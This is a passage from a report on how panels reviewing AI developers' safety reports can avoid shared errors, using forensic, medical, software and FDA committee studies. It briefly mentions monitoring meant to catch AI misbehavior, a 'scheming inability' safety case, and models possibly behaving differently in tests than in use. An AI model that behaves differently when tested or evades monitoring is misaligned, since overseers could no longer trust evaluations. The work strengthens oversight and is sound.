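Forensic scientists use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which is much like commit-first review. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, an examiner first studies a trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then compares the two and documents any change to the first analysis, and the procedure limits which changes are allowed. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of the Brandon Mayfield case, in which its examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint to an innocent man. An official inquiry had found that circular reasoning contributed to the mistake.

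An expanded version of the procedure sets the order in which examiners see all the relevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that they should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. An AI safety panel could apply the same rule by showing reviewers the logs and scores before the developer's interpretation of them.

There is good evidence that knowing an earlier verdict can affect experts' judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines. In one experiment, examiners who learned that an earlier fingerprint match had been a mistake tended to abandon matches they had made. Numbers can have the same effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought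 two faces looked more alike when they believed software had given the pair a high similarity score, although the scores were random.

It is less clear that judging the evidence first protects anyone. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people who work on death investigations the autopsy photographs from four shootings. Everyone saw the same photographs, but some received background information suggesting suicide and others received information suggesting homicide. Participants answered once after the photographs and once after the background, in an order the researchers assigned at random. With the suicide background, the final answers included 153 suicides and 25 homicides. With the homicide background, they included 10 suicides and 181 homicides.

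Participants who judged the photographs first were still influenced by the background. By Dror and colleagues' measure, answers shifted by 45.4 percent when the background came second, compared with 16.3 percent when the photographs came second. Final answers also matched the background more often when it came last. Among people who received the suicide background, 68 percent gave suicide as their final answer if they had judged the photographs first, and 45 percent if they had read the background first. For the homicide background, the figures were 80 and 59 percent.

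Much of this shift may have been reasonable, because photographs of a single gunshot wound are often not enough to determine who fired, and the background contained relevant facts. More than a third of the answers were also missing. A developer's conclusion should carry less weight than such background if reviewers already have the evidence behind it. Still, the experiment is a good reason for a panel to preserve reviewers' first judgments and not rely on them to stick to those judgments.

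Experiments with AI advice more closely resemble a reviewer reading somebody else's verdict. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier studies in which people who saw the advice first decided faster and felt more confident, but anchored on it more often. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI tool's opinion from the start, and eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing it.

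When the tool flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its opinion from the start agreed with it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91 and 90 percent. But those who saw the opinion from the start agreed more with one another, scoring 0.55 against 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The same effect in a panel would mean more agreement with almost no gain in accuracy.

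The radiologists anchored very little on findings critical for the animal, where the figures were 67 and 65 percent. If they took more care with those findings, reviewers of catastrophic risks might also take more care. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who judged first were right 66 percent of the time when the tool was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

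*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested many more people, 199 online participants, on a much simpler task. They looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them wrong advice a quarter of the time. Three designs encouraged people to think before relying on the advice: deciding first, waiting 30 seconds for it, or having to request it. Together, these designs reduced the share who followed wrong advice about which ingredient to replace from 64 to 48 percent. They did not improve overall accuracy, and the experiment found no significant difference between them, so it does not show that deciding first works best.

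The same experiment supports keeping the first judgments. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw its advice picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent under the three designs and 8 percent when people saw the advice immediately.

However, withholding good advice until people have made their own judgment can make their final answers worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial with 70 physicians and an AI model that outperformed them on the test cases. Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it came second, compared with 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A developer may also know more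 than its reviewers, but unlike the AI in this trial, it has an interest in what they conclude.

Reviewers who commit first might also become too attached to their own answers. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study revised only 5 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI tool, although the tool was more accurate than they were. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this kind of anchoring with 108 computer science researchers. Half of them reviewed a paper whose main chart appeared to have frozen, which made its results look much weaker than they were. They then saw the working chart and could revise their scores. The other half saw the working chart from the start.

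The first group gave the paper an average of 5.5 out of 10, then raised this to 5.9. The second group gave it 6.0. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring, though with 54 people in each group they could have missed a modest effect. Revising a score was also easy, because the correction was obvious and the reviewers could blame the website for their mistake. The study tested anchoring on one's own first score, so it provides little evidence about whether hiding a developer's conclusion helps.

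### Applying this to AI safety panels

None of these experiments tested commit-first review on people who assess AI safety reports. The closest is probably *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which studied people checking whether an AI's statements were true. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions where a model was unsure. People who saw the model's two best answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the model was right, but not significantly more accurate when it was wrong. Both results favor showing reviewers evidence before verdicts, although neither study was about a developer's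 conclusion.

A developer usually writes a safety summary to show that a risk is acceptable, so most of its claims are assurances, such as that a safeguard works or that monitoring would catch misbehavior. If reviewers treat assurances the way the code auditors did, they will check the most common kind of claim the least.

Human reviewers may well behave differently from the code auditors, who judged one short function at a time and had the lines that contradicted a false claim in front of them. Safety reviewers may have to keep track of hundreds of claims over nearly 200 pages, which probably makes them more likely to let an assurance pass. But they also have weeks to work, can ask questions, and may have been chosen because they are known for skepticism. METR did not hide Anthropic's conclusions from its reviewers, and it still disputed several of the company's assurances, so experts can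 resist a conclusion they have read. It is unknown whether they would have found more problems if they had not seen the conclusions first.

Commit-first review also leaves many assurances in the first packet, because they are part of the evidence. A reviewer may accept an assurance such as "Staff checked 20 of the scores by hand" even without seeing the developer's conclusion. A panel should therefore have somebody check the most important assurances separately, against the original records. The evidence for separate checking comes from AI models, but it is somewhat stronger than the evidence for committing first. Commit-first review is still worth trying, because it takes little extra work and records each reviewer's reading of the evidence before the developer's argument can affect it.

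### Costs and cases where withholding is pointless

Withholding the conclusion can remove context that reviewers need. A sudden drop in a score may look alarming until the developer explains that a test server failed. The organizer can keep factual explanations in the first packet and move opinions to the second, but some sentences contain both, and whoever decides where they go gains influence over the panel.

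Judging first seems to add little time. The radiologists took no longer when they did so. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, but the difference was not significant. Among those who followed the instructions exactly, the difference was 92 seconds. For a safety panel, preparing two packets would probably take more work than recording two judgments.

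Reviewers often already know the developer's conclusion. If a company has released a model, it evidently considers the risk acceptable. Sometimes a document's title reveals the conclusion, as with Google DeepMind's "scheming inability" safety case. Telling reviewers to ignore the conclusion is a poor substitute for withholding it. In the physicians' trial, the AI was instructed to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. An AI reviewer should therefore make its first judgment in a session that does not contain the conclusion.

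If the reviewers are people, the panel can collect their first judgments before the developer publishes, or ask them to write down what they have already heard. It can also withhold details they don't yet know. For example, a reviewer who knows that Anthropic considers its models low-risk can still estimate how much AI has accelerated the company's research before seeing the company's own figure.

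Withholding the developer's conclusion is pointless if reviewers already know it, or if a single record can settle the question, such as a question about how many people answered a survey. It also makes little sense when the panel's only task is to judge the developer's argument, because reviewers can't judge whether an argument supports a conclusion they haven't read.

Withholding the developer's conclusion also does not help when the summary omits the decisive evidence. The three reviewers in the original network example would probably have judged the risk low even without seeing the conclusion. At least one of them might have had the missing evidence if the panel had given its members different files.

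## Giving reviewers different material or different tasks

If reviewers read different material, a gap in one document doesn't mislead all of them. In the hypothetical network test, the panel could have given the cryptographer the developer's summary and the bank regulator the log of every run. The regulator might then have seen that a second run was under way and succeeding far more often than the first.

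A panel can vary which evidence its members read, in what order, in whose summary, or with what question in mind. Each of these reduces a different shared error:

| Design | Shared error it can reduce | Shared error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate portions of the evidence | A mistake or omission in one portion | Evidence missing from every portion |
| The same evidence in different orders | Too much weight on whatever comes first or last | Anything wrong with the evidence itself |
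| Competing summaries by different authors | One author's selection and wording | Faults in the data that both authors used |
| The same evidence with different questions | Everybody checking the same few things | Gaps in the evidence, and points that are hard from any angle |

Changing the order in which reviewers read the material takes the least work, though there seem to be no experiments on it with safety panels. In Dror and colleagues' experiment, death investigators gave more weight to background information when they read it last. If half a panel reads the incident records last and the other half the test results, effects like this should partly cancel out.

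### Different questions about the same evidence

Software engineers have tested this design on requirements documents, which describe what a program has to do. In perspective-based reading, each member of a team takes the role of someone who will use the document and makes something from it. The "tester" devises a test for every requirement, the "designer" sketches the program, and the "user" writes a manual. Trying to write a test can expose a vague requirement that looked fine when read.

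Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried this with software developers at NASA. The developers first read documents in their usual way, looking for flaws that the researchers had planted. They then learned one of the three perspectives and read other documents. Everyone worked alone. The researchers afterwards grouped the developers into every possible hypothetical team of three and counted a flaw as found if any member had found it.

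| Run and type of document | Flaws found by teams, usual reading | Flaws found by teams, three perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot, cash machine and parking garage | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994 pilot, NASA flight software | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, cash machine and parking garage | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA flight software | 79.3% | 85.3% |

Both differences in 1995 were statistically significant, while those in the pilot could have been chance.

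Teams could have improved because their members found different flaws or because each member found more. On the cash machine and parking garage documents in 1995, the average reader's detection rate rose from 24.6 to 32.1 percent. At those rates, a team of three readers who found flaws independently would have found about 57 and 69 percent of them. Most of the teams' 14-point gain probably came from more thorough individual reading, and only a little from less overlap. Practice may explain some of the gain, since everyone used the usual method first.

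Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested directly whether reviewers with different perspectives find different flaws. They gave 30 students the cash machine and parking garage documents and assigned ten students to each perspective. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many flaws they found or in which ones, and a simulation suggested that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences.

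Regnell and colleagues also list nine earlier experiments, whose results conflict. All three that compared perspectives with unguided reading found an advantage for perspectives. Of the five that told each reader to look for a particular type of flaw, two found an advantage, two found none and one had mixed results. The ninth compared two versions of perspective-based reading and found no benefit from more detailed instructions.

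Reviewers will probably read more carefully if the panel assigns them different questions, especially if each has to produce something, such as an attack plan or a recalculated result. The panel should not assume that their errors will then be independent.

At least one reviewer should start from the original records and check the summary against them, because it is hard to notice what a summary lacks just by reading it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AI judges checked notes on medical visits. The judges were good at noticing added or altered facts but did little better than chance at noticing missing ones, even when told to check for completeness. Their detection of missing facts partly recovered when they took each fact in the transcript and looked for it in the note. A safety reviewer could similarly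 pick twenty runs from the developer's log and look for each one in the report.

### Separate work from one specification

Giving the same task to people who never speak to each other does not make their errors independent either. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer, which works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

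Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and required each program to pass 200 tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

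Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the preliminary analysis found that every one involved programs from both.

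Knight and Leveson attribute the shared failures to the difficulty of the problem, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Their count would also have missed most errors in the specification. If the specification had given the wrong launch conditions, all 27 programs and the reference program would probably have made the same error, and Knight and Leveson would have scored the programs as correct. A panel that reads a misleading summary has this problem in addition to the one Knight and Leveson measured.

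They concluded that extra programs may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Nor can experiments justify assuming independence among reviewers on a panel that assesses catastrophic risks, because the panel reviews so few systems.

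For AI judges, a reference answer plays much the same role as the specification. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that giving judges shared reference answers can raise their agreement. They worry that it could also spread one error across a whole panel, though this has not yet been shown. An easy precaution would be to give the reference answers to only half of the judges and have a person examine the cases where the two halves disagree.

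### Competing summaries and second arguments

US drug regulation already uses competing summaries. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults an advisory committee about a new drug, the members normally receive one briefing document from the company that wants to sell it and another from the agency's reviewers. The company decides which analyses to emphasize, but the agency's staff have the trial data and can run their own. If the company reports an average benefit across two trials, the agency can point out that the entire benefit came from one trial.

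The FDA does not always keep the documents separate. In November 2020, the agency and Biogen gave a committee one combined document on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The agency's main assessment was favorable, and a critical analysis by one of its own statisticians was in an appendix, so members had to read a long way to find the strongest objections. Most members still rejected the case for the drug, so a combined document does not necessarily decide the outcome.

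Every committee member receives both documents, so the second can expose an omission in the first, but both can still pass on faults in the trials themselves. For an AI panel, whoever writes the second document should have the developer's raw records, because a rival summary based on the published risk report will mostly repeat the report's omissions in a more skeptical tone.

The value of a second source of reassurance depends on what it has in common with the first. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated this for a claim that a computerized safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One argument is that the system passed thousands of tests. This assumes that the testers can recognize a failure. The other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which assumes that the specification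 is right. If the engineers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, both assumptions may be false.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the two assumptions each have an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that both are false is 10 percent, compared with 4 percent if they failed independently. The proof alone leaves 12 percent doubt about the claim, the tests alone leave 7.4 percent, and the two together leave 6.2 percent. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the arguments were independent, would give 0.9 percent.

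The second argument helps when only the first argument's assumption is false. If both assumptions are false, the tests and the proof can both succeed for the same bad reason, so the second success adds little evidence.

The result is better in a second example, where each argument alone leaves 12 percent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 percent. The starting beliefs differ from the first example's in several ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the two assumptions are also less likely to fail together than if they were independent. (Littlewood and Wright's text describes the link as positive, but the probabilities they print imply a negative one.) The combined doubt is still about three times what multiplying the two separate doubts would give.

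A successful result can also reduce confidence. In an extreme example, adding a successful proof to successful tests lowered confidence from 99.96 to 96.7 percent. Under the example's assumptions, a program always passes when its specification is wrong, so a pass can be a reason to suspect the specification. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, but a panel should be equally suspicious of a safety test that every AI model passes.

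*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that several diverse arguments might increase confidence in claims about AI, but leaves the question open. A developer might argue that its model cannot break into networks and, separately, that monitoring would catch any attempt. If the evidence for both comes from tests, both depend on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Assigning one reviewer to each argument would not protect the panel if that assumption is false, so checking it should be someone's job.

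### The risk that reviewers won't share what they know

Dividing the evidence can also make a panel worse. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person votes guilty because they know more incriminating facts than exonerating ones, although the group as a whole has three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

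Talking may not solve the problem, because conversation favors what everyone already knows. If each of six reviewers has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all six know has an 88 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one of them knows. Groups also tend to repeat shared arguments more often, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

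*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, but the groups still did worse than they would have done by guessing.

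*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found that both people and AI models were less accurate in groups with divided information than alone with all the facts. On three tasks, people in groups with divided information were right 38.5 percent of the time after discussion, while people who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4 percent of the time before any discussion. Across 15 AI models and 65 tasks, the figures were 30.1 percent for groups and 80.7 percent for single models with all the facts. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though only five tasks used groups that large.

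These experiments probably overstate the danger for an ordinary panel, because researchers design the tasks so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer. If a panel's shared material is sound, its members can neglect the rest and still be right. But the main reason to divide the evidence is that the shared material might be misleading, so a panel that divides its evidence needs some protection against hidden profiles.

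The best protection is to have reviewers write down their findings privately, then share all the findings with everyone before discussion begins. Li and colleagues tested a similar method on 18 tasks by putting everything each AI agent knew into its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent, so the models could evidently use the facts once they had them.

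Asking agents to share information was much less effective than requiring them to. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all information raised accuracy only from 23 to 47 percent. Under a lighter set of rules, every agent had to offer one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds, along with a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. These rules raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

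These models are now old, and each agent had only a few facts to disclose. A person with a hundred pages has to choose what to write down and may leave out the detail that matters. Still, research on people supports the same conclusion. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* and found that teams shared more information when discussion was structured and less when information was divided among members. Lightle and colleagues identify forgetting as part of the problem, so reviewers have good reason to record findings as they read.

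### An allocation for six reviewers

A panel of six might have three bodies of evidence about the network test. Body A is the developer's report, body B is the log of every run, and body C contains an outside laboratory's tests and any incident records. Everyone also receives a common core with the exact claim, the definitions and the test conditions. Each reviewer starts with two of the three bodies:

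| Reviewer | Reads first | Reads second | Particular task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Plan the most likely route to a successful attack |
| 2 | B | A | Look for each sampled run in the developer's report |
| 3 | B | C | Recalculate the main results |
| 4 | C | B | Plan the most likely route to a successful attack |
| 5 | C | A | Look for each outside result and incident in the developer's report |
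| 6 | A | C | Recalculate the main results |

Each body has four readers, two of whom read it first, and among them they cover all three kinds of task.

Each reviewer records their findings, with page references, and a first verdict, which can be "cannot tell." The panel's staff combine the findings into one list and mark which reviewers had the evidence for each. Each reviewer then receives the list and the body they haven't read, discusses the case with the others and records a second verdict. If the panel is also withholding the developer's conclusion, the staff remove it from body A and reveal it afterwards.

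Giving each reviewer two bodies is a compromise. The table below assumes that each reader has an independent 70 percent chance of noticing a decisive item, such as the log entry for the second run:

| Bodies each reviewer reads at first | Readers per body | Chance that somebody notices the item | Reviewers unaffected if one body is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 91.0% | 4 of 6 |
| Two | 4 | 99.2% | 2 of 6 |
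| All three | 6 | 99.9% | None |

If each reviewer reads two of the three bodies of material, the panel is almost as likely to notice the item as if everyone had read everything, and each reviewer has a third less to read. These chances are optimistic because an item that one reader misses is often hard for the others to notice too, which is another reason to have four readers for each body instead of two.

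At this stage the panel needs the list of findings. Reviewer 3, for example, might report that the model was succeeding in nearly half its attempts with hacking software, which reviewers 5 and 6 could not have known. The panel should not settle the case by a vote on the first verdicts, because if the developer's report is misleading, the four reviewers who have read it could outvote reviewers 3 and 4, who have not. Once everyone has read everything, the panel again depends on one shared body of evidence, but a much better one than the developer's report alone.

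Giving reviewers different material or tasks makes their first verdicts hard to compare. Reviewers 1 and 3 may disagree only because they read different material. Reviewers 1 and 2 read the same material, but the reading order or their tasks could still explain a disagreement. A panel that wants a cleaner comparison can give each pair with the same material the same task and order too, though this reduces variety. It is also hard for a commissioner to compare the first verdicts with those of another panel that divided its evidence differently.

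The second verdicts are easier to compare because every reviewer has read the same file by then. But the reviewers have also read and argued about each other's findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been at the start. As in commit-first review, the panel should keep both sets of verdicts, but it should also record what each reviewer had read before giving each verdict.

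## Collecting the judgements and combining them

Once its members have read their material, a panel has to turn several opinions into one verdict. Reviewers who hear one another's views too early can end up making the same mistake even if they read different files. A panel can limit this with a five-step procedure:

1. Each reviewer, working alone, writes down a verdict, a probability and the reasons for both.
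2. The panel's staff wait until they have every judgment, then show them all to everyone at once.
3. The reviewers discuss their reasons and put questions to the developer.
4. Each reviewer privately writes a second judgment and explains any change.
5. The panel publishes both rounds, with any dissent in the dissenter's own words.

If a panel also withholds the developer's conclusion, it should reveal that conclusion and record each reviewer's response before the second step. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the developer or a colleague changed a reviewer's mind.

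### Why reviewers should write before they talk

The shared summary already gives reviewers one common source of error. If they talk before they write, whoever speaks first can become another.

As calculated earlier, if seven independent reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of reading a sound summary correctly, a majority is right about 97 percent of the time. Now suppose one reviewer speaks first, and each of the other six has a 25 percent chance of adopting that view. Each reviewer is still right 80 percent of the time, because the view they copy is as reliable as their own. But the majority is right only about 90 percent of the time, so it makes roughly three times as many errors. If one summary in ten is misleading, as in the earlier worked example, this copying lowers the panel's overall accuracy from 87 to 82 percent.

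Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a similar effect on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. The more public information users viewed before making a forecast, the less weight they put on their private information. Da and Huang then worked with the company to run experiments that restricted what randomly chosen users could see. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and Estimize switched to a "blind" format in November 2015.

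### Voting order in US drug committees

The best evidence on herding among expert reviewers comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted and why. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 1, 2007, members have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons, and they state and explain their votes only after the count.

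*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analyzes 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change. Votes were unanimous on 48 percent of questions under sequential voting and 29 percent under simultaneous voting. Members can agree for many reasons, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate herding from other causes of agreement. In the model, some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also take earlier votes into account.

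An estimated 48 percent of members (give or take 4 points) took earlier votes into account. This usually didn't change their vote, because the earlier votes agreed with what they already thought. About 9 percent of sequential votes were herd votes, in which the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes.

Even so few herd votes can make a committee look much more united. In one of Newham and Midjord's simulations, herd votes raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9 to 25 percent. Temporary members were also more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 versus 38 percent). Many AI safety reviewers serve on a panel only once, so they may be more like the temporary members.

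In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou offer another explanation for the fall in unanimity. They studied 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After adjusting for the product, the committee's membership and the wording of the question, they estimated that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5 to 32.1 percent.

They also used the transcripts to measure how widely each discussion ranged, based on how much the words differed in meaning. Discussions became broader after the voting rule changed, and this broadening accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect of the voting rule was not statistically significant, though that does not show it was zero.

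Chan and Markou think that members who cannot see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have more reason to question them beforehand. The share of questions that members addressed to one another by name did rise, from 8.0 to 9.9 percent, and speaking time became more equal. If this explanation is right, a safety panel should tell its reviewers at the start that their second judgments will be private.

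Committees may also have made better decisions after the change, but the evidence is weaker:

| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn for safety or efficacy reasons | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning, the FDA's strongest safety warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning made stronger | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

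After Chan and Markou adjusted for the shorter time newer drugs had been on the market, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The committees recommended about the same share of drugs as before, so they had not simply become stricter. But all the committees changed how they voted at the same time, which left no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Chan and Markou adjusted for those conflicts, but other regulatory changes could still explain part of the improvement.

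### Who speaks first in peer review

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of discussion order at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and found no herding. The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. They asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers and the least favorable to open it for the other 789. They later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that the two groups would differ only in who spoke first.

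Not every reviewer complied, but the requests had a large effect on who opened the discussions. The most favorable reviewer opened 53 percent of the discussions in one group and 9 percent in the other. The reviewers who opened discussions had given the paper an average score of 4.0 out of 6 in the first group and 2.8 in the second.

The conference accepted 21 percent of the papers in the first group and 25 percent of those in the second. If reviewers followed whoever spoke first, the first group should have had the higher rate. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 points lower for the first group to 1 point higher, so a large effect in the expected direction is unlikely.

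Stelmakh and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found that first speakers influence the group, but mostly when those speakers had chosen to go first. Volunteers may be more assertive and would perhaps have dominated the discussion anyway. In one earlier experiment, randomly chosen first speakers had much less influence than volunteers.

The ICML reviewers had also submitted written reviews before the discussion, much as in the procedure above. Committing to a view in writing may have made them less easily swayed by the first speaker, but the trial cannot show this because it had no comparison group that held the discussion before writing reviews. A panel that collects written judgments can reasonably let the reviewer with the least common view speak first, since this trial gives little reason to think that doing so will bias the result.

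Discussion reduced the spread of the reviewers' scores by about a fifth, while the average hardly moved. But greater agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but not with the members of other pairs. If it had been leading them to the right answer, the pairs should also have moved closer to one another.

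This is a reason to keep the first judgments, but it doesn't justify abolishing discussion. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modeled FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that cutting discussion time would generally make recommendations much less accurate. In their model, discussion helps because the committee gets new information when the company and FDA staff answer members' questions. A safety panel should probably spend much of its discussion time questioning people who have the developer's records, because reviewers who only repeat the shared summary to one another will become more confident without learning anything.

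### Publishing both rounds

Suppose six reviewers first put a risk at 5 percent and one puts it at 90 percent, and after discussion all seven say 90 percent. Readers who see both rounds can tell that one reviewer found something and convinced the rest. If the panel publishes only the final verdict, readers can't tell whether all seven agreed from the start. If the lone reviewer instead gives in and the panel publishes only the final 5 percent, readers won't know that anyone objected.

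The panel should publish its full record of both rounds, not only the final verdict. Dissenters should write their own statements, because the majority may weaken an objection when summarizing it. The developer may need to redact confidential facts from a dissent, but the panel should still be able to say that someone dissented and how serious the objection was.

The FDA kept its advisory committee members' votes public when it made them simultaneous (Urfalino and Costa 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*). However, publishing names can discourage reviewers from approving a system. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers members who care about both the committee's decision and whether they personally voted for the right option. A safety reviewer who fears public blame for missing a danger might object to every system. A panel could identify its judgments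 by number and list its members separately, although readers may still guess who wrote a very specialized dissent.

### Six reassured reviewers and one who found a flaw

A panel also needs a rule for combining the judgments. In the hypothetical network test, the developer claims no more than 10 successes in 100 attempts. Suppose six reviewers have read only the summary, and each sees a 5 percent chance that this claim is false. The seventh has found the second run, with its 45 successes, in the developer's log and puts the chance at 90 percent.

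| Rule | Result | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17 percent | It raises the figure, but the figure doesn't show that anyone found anything |
| Median (the middle judgment) | 5 percent | It has no effect |
| Majority vote | Claim accepted, 6 to 1 | It survives only as a dissent |
| One well-supported serious objection triggers further inquiry | No verdict yet | The staff get the log and all seven reviewers read it |

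The median would still be 5 percent if three of the seven had found the log. The median is useful when an extreme judgment is probably a mistake, for example because a reviewer misread the scale. An average uses every judgment, so it suits estimates where reviewers have similar information and are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. Majority voting suits a yes-or-no question that each reviewer is more likely to get right than wrong.

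None of these three rules suits the network test, because the seventh reviewer has a fact the other six lack, rather than a different interpretation of the same evidence. The panel can check that fact.

The objection rule is also much better than majority voting at catching flaws that are easy to miss. If each of seven reviewers has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 92 percent of the time, but a majority will do so only 13 percent of the time.

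The disadvantage is false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of raising a mistaken objection, a panel of seven will hold a needless inquiry into about half of all sound systems. The panel can reduce this by requiring an objector to cite a specific page or record, explain how it could change the verdict, and say what evidence would settle the matter. If that lowers each reviewer's chance of a mistaken objection to 2 percent, needless inquiries fall to 13 percent of sound systems.

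An objection should lead to an inquiry rather than decide the verdict, because otherwise the most nervous reviewer would have a veto. After the inquiry, the reviewers write their second judgments, and the panel can vote or report the range of judgments. If the developer refuses to provide the record, the panel should publish the refusal and leave the objection open.

FDA committees seem to work similarly. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that most of them in effect keep asking questions until every member is ready to stop, so one doubtful member can prolong the discussion. They model the final vote as a simple majority. When they simulated looser rules for ending discussion, the effects varied between committees, so the objection rule may not suit every panel.

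### Palley and Soll's correction for shared information

When a question needs a single number, the plain average also gives too much weight to what every reviewer has read. Suppose seven reviewers have all read the shared summary, and each has one piece of private evidence, such as experience with a similar model. If the summary and each private piece are equally informative, each reviewer sensibly gives half the weight to the summary and half to their own evidence.

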